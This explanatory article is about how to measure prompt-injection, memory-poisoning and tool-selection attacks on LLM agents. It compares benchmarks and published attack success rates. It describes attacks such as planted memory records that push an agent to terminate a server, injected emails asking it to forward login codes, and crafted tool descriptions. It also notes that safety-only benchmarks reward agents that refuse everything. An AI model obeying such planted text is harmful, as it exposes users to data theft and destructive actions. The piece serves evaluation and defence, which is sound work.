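Suppose an attacker plants a record in the memory of the agent that manages web-07, hoping the agent will call `terminate_instance` before diagnosing the fault. A researcher tests the agent on 100 server faults with the record in place. The memory system returns the record in 60 of them. The agent terminates the server before diagnosing the fault in 35 of the 100, and in 30 of those 35 it had seen the record.

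The researcher also runs the same 100 faults with a clean memory, and the agent handles 50 of them correctly. With the planted record, it terminates the server first in 21 of these 50. The invented results give three different success rates:

| Denominator | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| All attacked faults | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Faults in which the agent saw the record | 30 / 60 | 50% |
| Faults the agent handles correctly without the attack | 21 / 50 | 42% |

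The 35% is the figure for an operator who wants to know what happens once such a record gets into the memory. The 50% is a better measure of the model, because it leaves out the faults in which the memory system never showed the model the record. The 42% doesn't count the agent's ordinary failures as the attacker's successes, but it makes agents harder to compare, because a weak agent is scored on fewer and probably easier faults.

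Published figures use all three approaches. Anthropic has reported an ASR of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 in browser tests without extra safeguards, counting only the attacks that the model encountered, so a page the agent never opened did not count as an attack it had resisted. For a later browser test, reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic chose 129 environments in which the agent always views the attack, so the first two denominators are the same. In *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if the agent completed the task with a clean memory and failed it after the attack.

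### The same mistake without an attack

In the web-07 example, suppose the agent with a clean memory also terminated the server first in 12 of the 100 faults. The attack then raised the rate by 23 percentage points, from 12% to 35%. If the clean rate had been 33%, the same ASR of 35% would be almost no evidence that the attack worked.

In a fault-by-fault comparison of the runs, the attack added terminations in 24 faults, and in one fault the agent terminated the server only with the clean memory, which again makes a net change of 23. Some of these changes would also appear between two clean runs, because a model's output varies. Researchers can estimate how many by running the clean version more than once.

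This baseline matters most when the attacker wants something that the agent might do anyway. Few agents send a user's savings to a stranger by mistake, so the clean rate of that outcome is close to zero. But an error-prone agent may call `terminate_instance` too early even without an attack.

### Planting a tool in the library

An attacker can manipulate tool choice by publishing a malicious tool, without access to the agent's data. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, tested such an attack, called ToolHijacker, on two libraries, one with 199 tools from MetaTool and one with 9,650 from ToolBench. For each library, they chose seven target tasks and collected 100 wordings of each, or 700 requests. They added one malicious tool per target task. A retriever then listed five tools for each request, and the model had to choose one. The simulated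 attacker could not see the library, the retriever, the model or the test requests.

The attack has to succeed at both retrieval and selection. The *attack hit rate* (AHR) covers retrieval:

AHR = (attacked cases in which the agent is shown the planted item) / (all attacked cases)

Dividing the ASR by the AHR gives the share of these cases in which the model chose the planted tool. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, under the version of the attack that worked better against it.

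| | MetaTool | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| Right tool chosen without an attack | 100% | 98.14% |
| AHR | 100% | 95.14% |
| Planted tool chosen when retrieved | 96.43% | about 89% |
| ASR | 96.43% | 85.14% |

On ToolBench, the percentages mean that the retriever listed the planted tool for 666 requests and GPT-4o chose it for 596, or about 89% of 666. The 89% figure assumes that both measurements used the same retriever, as the paper implies.

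The attack success rate (ASR) was 11 points lower on ToolBench than on MetaTool. If the retriever had listed the planted tool every time and GPT-4o had chosen it at the same rate, the ASR on ToolBench would have been about 89%. Retrieval therefore explains roughly 4 of the 11 points, and the model's choices explain the other 7. The model rarely rejected the planted tool once it was on the list, which matters to a defender who only improves the retriever's filtering.

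AHR and ASR also depend on how many tools the retriever lists. On one MetaTool task, Shi and colleagues found that both were 89% when the retriever listed a single tool, which left the model no alternative. With more than three tools, AHR rose to 100% and ASR to about 99%. The longer lists offered the model more legitimate tools, but they also included the planted tool when it was not the closest match.

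The planted tool does not exist in the clean library, so its selection rate without an attack is zero by definition. Using zero as the baseline can overstate the attack's effect, because any new tool that seems to do the job might be chosen for some requests. An ordinary competing tool would be a better comparison, and a weaker version of the planted entry came close to providing one on the same MetaTool task. The retriever listed this version every time, but GPT-4o chose it for only 5% of requests, compared with 99% for the full version, so being listed was not enough to explain the full version's result.

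The test also required the model to pick a tool, so it could not decline or ask the user, as a deployed agent might. The model only named a tool without running it, so the ASR measures wrong choices and not the damage that would follow.

### Planting text in the results of tools

In another common design, all the tools are legitimate and the attacker plants text in the data they return. The user might ask the agent to summarize new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward a login code. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two benchmarks from 2024, use this design.

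InjecAgent checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool in 1,054 cases, built from 17 tools that serve the user and 62 that serve the attacker. AgentDojo, developed at ETH Zurich, has 97 user tasks and 629 attacked cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each attacked case combines a legitimate *user task* with a malicious *injection task*, according to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), a technical post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task, which a program verifies by checking the state of the simulated environment.

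| | ToolHijacker's tests | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker plants | A tool in the library | Text in a tool's result | Text in a tool's result |
| Attacked cases | 700 per library | 1,054 | 629 |
| When the attack succeeds | The model picks the planted tool | The agent calls the attacker's tool | The agent completes the attacker's task |
| Measure of legitimate work | Accuracy without an attack | None | Utility with and without an attack |

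As with ordinary tasks, checking tool names and checking the final state can give different results. If an agent calls the email tool but sends the login code to a mistyped address, only the check of tool names counts the attack as a success. Attack scorers also contain bugs, and CAISI's staff had to fix several in AgentDojo's cases before using those cases.

AgentDojo also measures how much of its legitimate work the agent completes. *Utility without attack* is the share of user tasks the agent completes without planted text, and *utility under attack* is the share it completes with planted text present. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's utility in AgentDojo fell from 69% to 50% under attack.

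A fall in how often the agent completes the user's task is not the same as an attack success rate (ASR). The planted text may confuse the agent so that it completes neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The agent may also complete both, summarizing the emails correctly and forwarding the code, which gives the user no reason to suspect an attack. This can't happen in ToolHijacker's tests because the model chooses only one tool. GPT-4o's ASR on ToolBench was 85.14%, so it can have chosen a right tool in at most 14.86% of the attacked requests, down from 98.14% without the attack.

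Of the 40 benchmarks in the survey, 24 report safety without any measure of utility. An agent that refuses every request would get a perfect score on many of these. Another 12 report safety and utility separately, three combine them into one score, and one tests whether agents refuse legitimate requests. Li and colleagues assigned the few benchmarks near the boundary between two categories to the closest one.

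### Fixed and adaptive attackers

An ASR depends on both the agent and the attack. When Shi and colleagues tried seven other attacks on GPT-4o with the same MetaTool requests, the success rates ranged from 0.43% to 37.29%, compared with 96.43% for ToolHijacker. A researcher who had tested only the weakest of the seven could have concluded that GPT-4o was almost immune. A low ASR therefore shows only that the tested attacks rarely succeeded, and a better attack may still work.

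Many benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, which is easy to rerun and gives every agent the same test. An *adaptive* attacker adjusts the attack to the system it faces. CAISI compared the two approaches in AgentDojo, using the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of the workspace tasks. They tested these attacks on workspace tasks they had held back, so any success was unlikely to come only from knowing the tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

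Fixed sets of attacks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting one attack benchmark because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement benchmark uses 1,130 attacks from a competition in which people tried to attack leading models in 28 new scenarios. Its makers chose attacks that had worked against several models, so the set is harder than a random sample of attacks would be.

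The result also depends on which models were used to collect the attacks. The new benchmark builds on an earlier public competition, in which over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts and found at least one successful attack against each of 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that worked against the more robust models often worked against weaker ones, but not the other way around. A set collected only from weak models would therefore make a robust model look safer than it is. When a benchmark uses attacks from a competition, a model targeted in that competition may also look worse than one that wasn't, because some of the attacks were designed specifically for it. Anthropic gives this reason for not comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the other models on the new benchmark.

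Tests described as adaptive differ in the advantages they give the attacker. In Anthropic's coding test for Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker had practiced on the same 40 scenarios later used in the test, which made the attack stronger than one prepared for unfamiliar tasks. But it had practiced against older models, so it could not look for weaknesses specific to Opus 5. The first choice raises the ASR and the second lowers it, and the published figures do not show which had more effect.

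### One attempt or many

An attacker who can send one malicious email can usually send another. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Anthropic reports that, on the competition-based benchmark, a single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%. The formula predicts about 38% for Sol after 15 attempts, nearly twice the measured rate, probably because *p* varies between scenarios. Extra attempts add little in scenarios where the agent is already easy to attack, and they mostly fail in scenarios where it is very hard to attack.

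CAISI found the same pattern with five injection tasks in AgentDojo, where the average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. The average rose no further than 80% because some tasks remained difficult. If each attempt at every task had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded.

When an attacker makes repeated attempts, success can also be measured per attempt or per scenario. In the coding test, the attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking turned on, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded against Opus 5, or about 45 of 8,000. Those successes came from 13 scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in 33% of scenarios. If each success had been equally likely to fall in any scenario, about 27 scenarios would have had at least one. Successes were even more concentrated in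 a parallel test, in which the agent operated a computer through its screen. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one of 14 scenarios, so fixing whatever went wrong in that scenario could bring the measured ASR down to zero.

The two rates can move in opposite directions. Anthropic tested a safeguard that inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the coding test with Claude Mythos 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41% with the safeguard, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Both changes may be due to chance, but reporting only one could mislead readers about the safeguard.

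The realistic number of attempts depends on the attacker's situation. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually do not know the details of the system they target, and that each new attempt increases the risk of detection. But when an attacker plants text on a public web page, every agent that reads the page is another attempt, and no single operator sees all of them.

### Agents that fail to carry out the attack

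An agent may obey the planted text and still not do what the attacker wanted. WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, counts partial successes as well as complete ones. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, attackers at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often lacked the ability to finish the attacker's task. WASP's developers call this "security by incompetence".

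Without further tests, an agent's errors on a long attack could look like greater caution about serious crimes. In one of CAISI's five injection tasks, the agent has to email a user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. If this takes ten tool calls, an agent that gets each call right 90% of the time will finish the task only about 35% of the time, even if it never resists. The same agent would succeed 90% of the time at sending a single harmless email, which takes one call.

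The software around the model can also make the ASR misleadingly low. A setup that produces no readable calls, like Phi-4-mini with its standard parser in BFCL's multi-turn tasks, would have an ASR of zero on any attack that requires a tool call.

Low utility without an attack suggests that an agent may fail the attacker's tasks because it is incapable, not because it resists. It does not prove this, because the user's tasks may be harder or easier than the attacker's. A more direct check is to give the agent the injection task as an ordinary user request in a simulated environment, and to record refusals separately from errors. If the agent can complete the task for a user but does not do so for an attacker, incapacity is an unlikely explanation. It also helps to record whether the agent takes the first step towards the attacker's goal, since an agent that starts to collect the files an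 attacker wants, for example, has already failed to resist. A more capable model could complete such an attack even if it were no more willing to obey planted text.

### How much harm a success does

ASR gives every success the same weight. CAISI's average of 57% covered five tasks, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. Attempts to get the program run often succeeded, and it could give the attacker a way into the user's computer. Stealing large amounts of data succeeded less often but would do far more damage than the email. CAISI therefore recommends looking at the rate for each injection task as well as the average.

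A benchmark can also weight each success by its harm. Only two of the 40 benchmarks in the survey do so: ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate tools, and ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet performance targets. Weights make the total more informative, but someone has to choose them, for example by deciding how many unwanted emails are as bad as one stolen database.

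Zou and colleagues avoid setting such weights by measuring how much of the user's task goes wrong. They study attacks that change an agent's stored memories. For each task, they define a number of checks, and the loss *L* is the share of the requirements that the agent fails to meet. Their measure, *counterfactual memory regret* (CMR), is the average additional loss compared with a clean memory:

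CMR = E[L_attacked − L_clean]

Here E is the average over tasks and runs. Suppose the web-07 task has three checks: the service is running again, no orders are missing, and the agent has recorded the cause of the fault. With a clean memory, the agent passes all three. One attack makes it fail only the third check, an additional loss of 0.33, and another makes it fail all three, an additional loss of 1. If the task counts as completed only when all checks pass, each attack counts as one success.

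Zou and colleagues selected changes to memory from a fixed set of candidates. The changes selected for attack success had an attack success rate (ASR) 17.8 points higher than randomly selected ones, but increased the loss by only 0.013 more. Those selected for loss increased it by 0.100 more than random ones, and their ASR was still high. A defense that mainly stops mild attacks could therefore lower the ASR but leave most of the damage in place.

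CMR also subtracts cases in which the attack improves the result, which ASR ignores. But it is a rough measure of harm because every check has the same weight, so missing orders count no more than a missing note about the cause. For AgentDojo, Zou and colleagues base the checks on the benchmark's criteria for completing the user's task. An agent that did everything the user asked and also forwarded a login code to the attacker could therefore show no additional loss.

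## What happens to the results when the backbone model changes?

Replacing the backbone model nearly always changes an agent's scores, but the size of the change depends on the test. To isolate the model's effect, researchers keep the tasks and tools the same. Newer and larger models usually score higher on tests of accuracy. Rankings are much less predictable when agents are under attack, and the same model can look safe in one study and easy to manipulate in another.

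### Nine models choosing an application

*AppSelectBench* (2025), a benchmark from Microsoft, tests tool selection at the level of whole desktop programs, with the model deciding which one to open. It covers 100 programs in twelve categories, such as office work, cloud storage and games, with about 1,000 tasks per program. An answer is correct if it is on the task's list of accepted programs.

Nine models were tested on the benchmark with three kinds of prompt: the request alone, the request with a few solved examples, and the request with a description of each program. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

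| Model | Request only | With examples | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.4 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56.7 | 56.9 | 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.2 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.1 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| Phi-4 | 50.4 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.0 | 45.7 | 37.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 2.4 | 24.4 | 2.4 |

A simple program that matched keywords in the request, such as "slide" for PowerPoint, scored 56.0%. Only three of the nine models beat it when given just the request, but seven did when also given the descriptions. GPT-5 led the much smaller GPT-4o mini by only about three points.

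The ranking of the models also depended on the information they received. Among the four models in the middle of the table, Phi-4 was the weakest when it saw only the request but the strongest when it was given descriptions. Teams that each compare backbone models with a single prompt could therefore pick different models if their prompts differ.

Some categories were hard for nearly every model. Average accuracy was 62% for streaming video but 35% for music players and 33% for games, and the order of the categories was similar across models. Stronger models scored higher in every category but did not close these gaps, so a better backbone alone would not be enough to close them.

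The answer lists may be part of the reason, because they can omit programs that would also work. For a request to find and play a particular song, one published example accepts only Spotify, although YouTube could also play it. Human reviewers approved 99.8% of the answers they checked, but they were judging whether the listed programs could do the task, not whether others were missing.

In about 77% of the wrong answers, the chosen program was in a different category from the correct one. Some of these were real confusions, such as choosing a cloud storage service to manage local files. But choosing YouTube instead of Spotify would probably also count as a different category, so the figure does not rule out problems with the answer lists.

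All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do considerably better. But newer models do not always lead on tool use. A small open model trained for tool calls was ahead of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in BFCL results until Kovalenko and Redchych rescored them, counting unnecessary destructive calls as failures.

### One memory attack on ten models

In *MemMorph*, Zhang and colleagues tested the same attack on ten backbone models from 2024 and 2025. They built three scenarios with tools from each of MetaTool, τ²-bench and ToolBench, and generated 200 tasks per scenario. Every task has a safe tool the agent should choose and a risky one it should avoid.

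In one τ²-bench scenario, a phone customer complains that the internet keeps dropping. The safe tool, `check_service_status`, only checks the connection. The risky tool, `reset_network_settings`, deletes the customer's custom settings and may cut off service. In a ToolBench scenario, the agent can check whether text messages have arrived or send new ones to many people at once.

For each scenario, the agent's memory held 300 ordinary records from successful runs and three planted records. The attack succeeded if the agent chose the risky tool. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

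| Model | MetaTool | τ²-bench | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.6 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 81.2 | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.5 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.1 | 57.5 | 68.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.6 | 50.5 | 74.7 |
| o4-mini | 72.7 | 52.8 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 56.1 | 81.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 77.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.6 | 64.7 | 70.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 85.9 | 53.8 | 84.7 |

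Every model chose the risky tool in more than half the tasks with all three sets of tools. The memory system returned at least one planted record in 91% to 94% of tasks, depending on the set, so the agent nearly always saw the attack. The lower rates on τ²-bench therefore come mostly from the agents' choices.

No model was consistently the safest. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest ASR on MetaTool and ToolBench but the third lowest on τ²-bench. Llama-3-70B had the highest ASR on τ²-bench and the second lowest on ToolBench. The models' average ASRs across the three benchmarks were fairly close, ranging from 65% for Qwen2.5-32B to 75% for Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues developed the attack using Llama-3-8B, which may have made it more effective against that model.

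The backbone mattered more for some of the four older attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison. ToolHijacker, which manipulates the tool library instead of the memory, had success rates on ToolBench ranging from 3.1% with Llama-3-70B to 55.2% with GPT-OSS-20B.

The choice of model can also change which attack succeeds more often. GCG and PoisonedRAG both plant records in memory, as MemMorph does. On ToolBench, GCG succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 53.1% of tasks, compared with 21.4% for PoisonedRAG. Against GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG succeeded more often, in 78.0% of tasks compared with 64.8% for GCG.

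### How much did the attack add?

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often the agents chose the risky tool with a clean memory. This matters because it seems an agent could easily choose that tool for some of the requests without any attack. In one example, a user asks the agent to check a website for performance or security problems, and the risky tool is a security scanner. In another, a user wants to understand their health risks, and the risky tool returns a person's genetic risk profile.

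The success rate of the weakest of the five attacks is a rough upper limit for the clean rate, assuming that this attack did not push the agent towards the safe tool. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ToolBench, the weakest attack succeeded in 4.1% of tasks and MemMorph in 70.4%, so MemMorph probably caused most of its successes. For GPT-OSS-20B on MetaTool, the weakest attack succeeded in 55.6% of tasks and MemMorph in 72.6%, so MemMorph may have added anywhere from 17 to 73 percentage points.

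It is also unclear how many runs each percentage is based on. If every model had attempted all 600 tasks per benchmark once, 18 successes would give 3.0% and 19 would give 3.2%, so the reported rate of 3.1% would be impossible. The rates must come from repeated runs or a different number of tasks. Small differences between models, such as the one between o4-mini and GPT-OSS-20B on MetaTool, are therefore not worth interpreting.

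### Why the same attack scored differently in two studies

ToolHijacker was much less successful in the tests by Zhang and colleagues than in its developers' own tests. Three backbone models appear in both studies. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in percent. For the developers' tests, it uses the version of the attack that worked better against GPT-4o.

| Model | MetaTool, original | MetaTool, rerun | ToolBench, original | ToolBench, rerun |
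|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.1 | 25.6 | 77.9 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.1 | 30.7 | 77.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 96.4 | 54.4 | 85.1 | 27.6 |

The difference for Llama-3-70B on ToolBench is more than 74 percentage points. Using the other version of ToolHijacker would not explain it, since that version succeeded even more often against this model in the original tests. But the two studies share little more than the names of the benchmarks and models:

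- **The attacker's goal.** In the original tests, the attacker wanted the model to choose a new tool written for the attack. In the rerun, success meant choosing a particular risky tool that was already among the agent's options and often did a different job from the one requested.
- **The tasks.** The original study used ordinary requests. The rerun used three scenarios per benchmark, all chosen because the wrong tool could do harm.
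- **The list of tools.** The original agents chose from five tools retrieved from the full library. The rerun's scenarios had five tools each for MetaTool and 8 to 12 for ToolBench.
- **The agent.** The original model only had to name a tool. The rerun used an agent that reasons before it acts and has a memory of successful runs, which might steer it towards the safe tool.

Neither study tested these differences one at a time, so nobody knows how much each contributed. The attacker's goal probably matters most, because it is easier to get a model to choose a tool that appears to do the job than one that doesn't. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks on memory work better than attacks on tool descriptions. That may be true in their scenarios, but part of the gap could come from running ToolHijacker on a problem it was not designed for.

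Results for the same model can differ between studies that use the same benchmark and attack. Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of evaluation software, includes a new implementation of AgentDojo. Its page reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 31.4% for GPT-4o, compared with 47.7% on the benchmark's original leaderboard. Without an attack, GPT-4o completed almost the same share of legitimate tasks in both, at 68.8% and 69.1%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two ASRs were close, at 8.5% and 7.3%. The new implementation uses its own agent software and a fixed version of the tasks, and these changes evidently affected the two models differently.

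### 34 models facing the same human attacks

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, gave every model the same attacks at the same point in an agent's work. Their benchmark, b³, freezes one step instead of running a whole agent, inserts the attack into everything the model would read at that point, and scores the model's next output. A model therefore cannot appear safe just because it failed earlier in the task and never reached the attack.

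The attacks came from a game in which 947 recruits tried to manipulate agents in ten applications. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues retried the successful ones on the seven models used in the game and kept the 210 that worked best on average.

Each application has three levels of protection: a basic system prompt, a stronger one, and a version in which the same model also judges whether something is wrong. The team ran each of 21 attacks five times on each of the 30 combinations, producing 3,150 outputs per model. The *vulnerability score* is the average success of these attempts on a scale from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Attempts can receive partial credit, so the score is not quite an ASR.

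Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest when they could reason before answering, and Haiku without reasoning was close behind. Turning reasoning on also helped most other models that offered the choice, but not two very small ones, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Model size mattered much less. Without reasoning, larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and some were slightly worse. With reasoning, larger models were modestly safer, with most of the gain between the smallest models and the next size up.

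Models available only through their makers' services generally did better than open ones, but those services may add filters around the model, while the open models ran without them. The best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 without reasoning.

The overall score combines attacks designed to make the model call a tool with attacks designed to extract its instructions or change its written answer. The models ranked differently depending on the kind of attack, so the model with the best overall score may not be the safest for an agent that can shut down servers. Bazinska and colleagues also did not measure whether the models could do their legitimate work.

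The choice of attacks may also have favored newer models. All 210 attacks had worked against the seven models in the game, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet but neither of the Claude 4.5 models. Bazinska and colleagues report that the ranking stayed similar when they varied the selection, but attack quality affected the ranking more than anything else they changed.

The strongest attacks are not public, to prevent misuse. Attacks scored 0.56 on average in the private set and 0.18 in the public one, so a model tested on the public set will get a much lower vulnerability score than an equally vulnerable model did in the study.

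### Tool descriptions that work on several models

An attacker promoting a tool often does not know which model will read its description. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether manipulated descriptions written with one model also influence other models.

The experiment used ten tasks from ToolBench, such as weather forecasts and language detection, with five suitable tools and 100 requests per task. The attack changed the name and description of one tool at a time. Because every tool was the target in turn, the average selection rate without an attack was about 20% for every model, whatever its initial preferences.

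In the main test, the same model wrote the new descriptions and chose between the tools. Sneh and colleagues compared the results with those from adding a fixed piece of promotional text to the original description. The table shows how often the models chose the target tool, in percent.

| Model | Unchanged | ToolTweak | Fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 |
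| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 |

Grok was most easily influenced by the fixed text, but DeepSeek was most easily influenced by ToolTweak. This could be partly because each model had to write its own ToolTweak attack. A low rate in the ToolTweak column can mean that the model was hard to influence, that it wrote poor descriptions, or both.

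The ToolTweak rates are also somewhat too high, because Sneh and colleagues tried up to ten versions of each description and reported the best result. If all ten versions had a true selection rate of 20% and their results on 100 requests varied independently, the best would average about 26% by luck alone. This could explain part of Llama's increase but very little of DeepSeek's.

When Sneh and colleagues tried the best tool descriptions on other models, the result depended mainly on which model was choosing the tool. DeepSeek picked the target tool about 60% of the time, regardless of which model had written the description. Gemini and Llama mostly picked it between 20% and 40% of the time. Newer models wrote descriptions that worked better on other models, and several models were most easily influenced by descriptions they had written themselves.

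Llama may resist the attack because it discounts promotional claims or because it makes little use of tool descriptions at all. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because all five tools in each task could do the job. A model that ignored descriptions and chose at random would pick the target 20% of the time with or without an attack, but it would be useless for selecting tools.

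### Do safety benchmarks rank models in the same order?

The survey of safety benchmarks by Li and colleagues includes an experiment with twelve models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its own user, AgentDojo and InjecAgent test whether it follows planted instructions, and ODCV-Bench tests whether it breaks rules to meet a performance target. The table shows five of the twelve models. According to the survey, a higher score means a less safe model on all four benchmarks.

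| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Li and colleagues measured the agreement between the four rankings with *Kendall's W*, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and 0 if they cancel out completely. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models, the formula without ties is

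W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

Rᵢ is the sum of model *i*'s ranks on the benchmarks, and R̄ is the average of these sums. If the same models always rank high, their sums are far from the average and W is large. Models with equal scores each get the average of the ranks they would occupy, and a correction for these ties makes the denominator of W smaller.

The survey reports W = 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results and concludes that the benchmarks do not agree on which models are safe. Four random rankings would produce an average W of 0.25, so this is low even for unrelated rankings. The reported p-value of 0.94 means that about 94% of sets of random rankings would agree at least this much. A value this low can occur by chance, but it can also occur when one ranking runs opposite to the others.

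### Is the AgentDojo column upside down?

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each score 1.00 on AgentDojo. If that score is the attack success rate, all three models completed the attacker's task in every case. Li and colleagues explain that these capable models follow all instructions, including planted ones. But the same three models obeyed none of the 50 planted instructions in InjecAgent.

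To reach a perfect attack success rate (ASR), three models would have had to obey every planted instruction and carry each one out without a serious mistake.

The word "security" may have caused a mix-up. Li and colleagues calculated the ASR as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which is correct if that score is the share of attacks that failed. If it is the share that succeeded, their calculation gives the share of attacks the agent resisted, and a calculated ASR of 1.00 would mean that no attack worked.

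Descriptions of AgentDojo's security score differ. Invariant Labs, a company that helped develop AgentDojo, describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. Inspect Evals defines it as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in parentheses, which is the opposite. Li and colleagues probably used the Inspect Evals implementation, because their experiment includes a set of tasks called "workspace plus" that was not in the original AgentDojo.

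Results for older models make a reversal more likely. In the Inspect Evals tests, planted instructions succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in only 8.5% of cases. A 100% success rate against Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model from the same company, would be surprising unless Li and colleagues used much stronger attacks. The Inspect version supplies only one standard attack.

Llama 4 Maverick's results are the main evidence that the AgentDojo column is not reversed. Its ASR on InjecAgent was 42%, by far the highest of any model, which seems to fit its printed AgentDojo score of 0.92. If the column is reversed, attacks on Llama succeeded in only 8% of AgentDojo cases. That is still possible, because AgentDojo requires the agent to complete the attacker's task, and a weaker model may fail. Li and colleagues also point out that the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's main task settings,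 but this would be true whether or not the column is reversed.

The survey's printed scores give W = 0.19 for the 11 models with complete scores after correcting for ties, which is somewhat higher than the reported 0.10 but still no evidence of agreement. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56, and agreement this strong would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. It would also remove a puzzling result in the printed scores, where models that better resist planted instructions tend to break more rules on ODCV-Bench (correlation −0.53). The correlation becomes +0.53, meaning that models safer on one benchmark tend to be safer on the other.

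However, the agreement depends heavily on Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the 11 models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the p-value is about 0.17, too high to rule out chance. InjecAgent adds almost nothing to the comparison because the other ten models all scored zero. The column is probably reversed, but confirming this would require the original logs. Until then, the experiment is weak evidence either way on whether safety benchmarks agree.

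MemMorph's results are a simpler test of whether rankings carry over, because only the scenarios and tools changed while the attack and scoring rule stayed the same. For its ten models on three sets of tools, W is 0.35, close to the average of 0.33 for three random rankings. A model's rank in resisting the attack in one set of scenarios was therefore little help in predicting its rank in another.

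### Are more capable models safer?

More capable models seem better at resisting planted instructions. Bazinska and colleagues compared their vulnerability scores with a separate index of agent performance and found that models that performed better were generally more secure. In the Inspect Evals tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more legitimate tasks than the older GPT-4o (83% against 69%) and followed attackers' instructions far less often.

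Developers have also trained newer models to resist attacks, so a correlation like this does not show that capability itself makes models safer. Comparing the same model with and without reasoning gives better evidence. Reasoning improved security for most models in b³, perhaps because it helped them identify instructions that did not come from the user.

A backbone model's security depends on more than its capability. The two most capable models in b³, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked 8th and 14th for security. Security also varies widely among newer models. In Anthropic's tests with competition attacks, a single attempt succeeded about 15 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5.

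The advantage may also be smaller when the attack looks like ordinary information. A careful model has reason to suspect a planted command to forward a login code, because the command conflicts with the user's request, but a false note about an earlier server fault looks like something the agent is supposed to use. This might be why Claude Opus 4.1 was no safer than much weaker models against MemMorph, although no study has tested that explanation.

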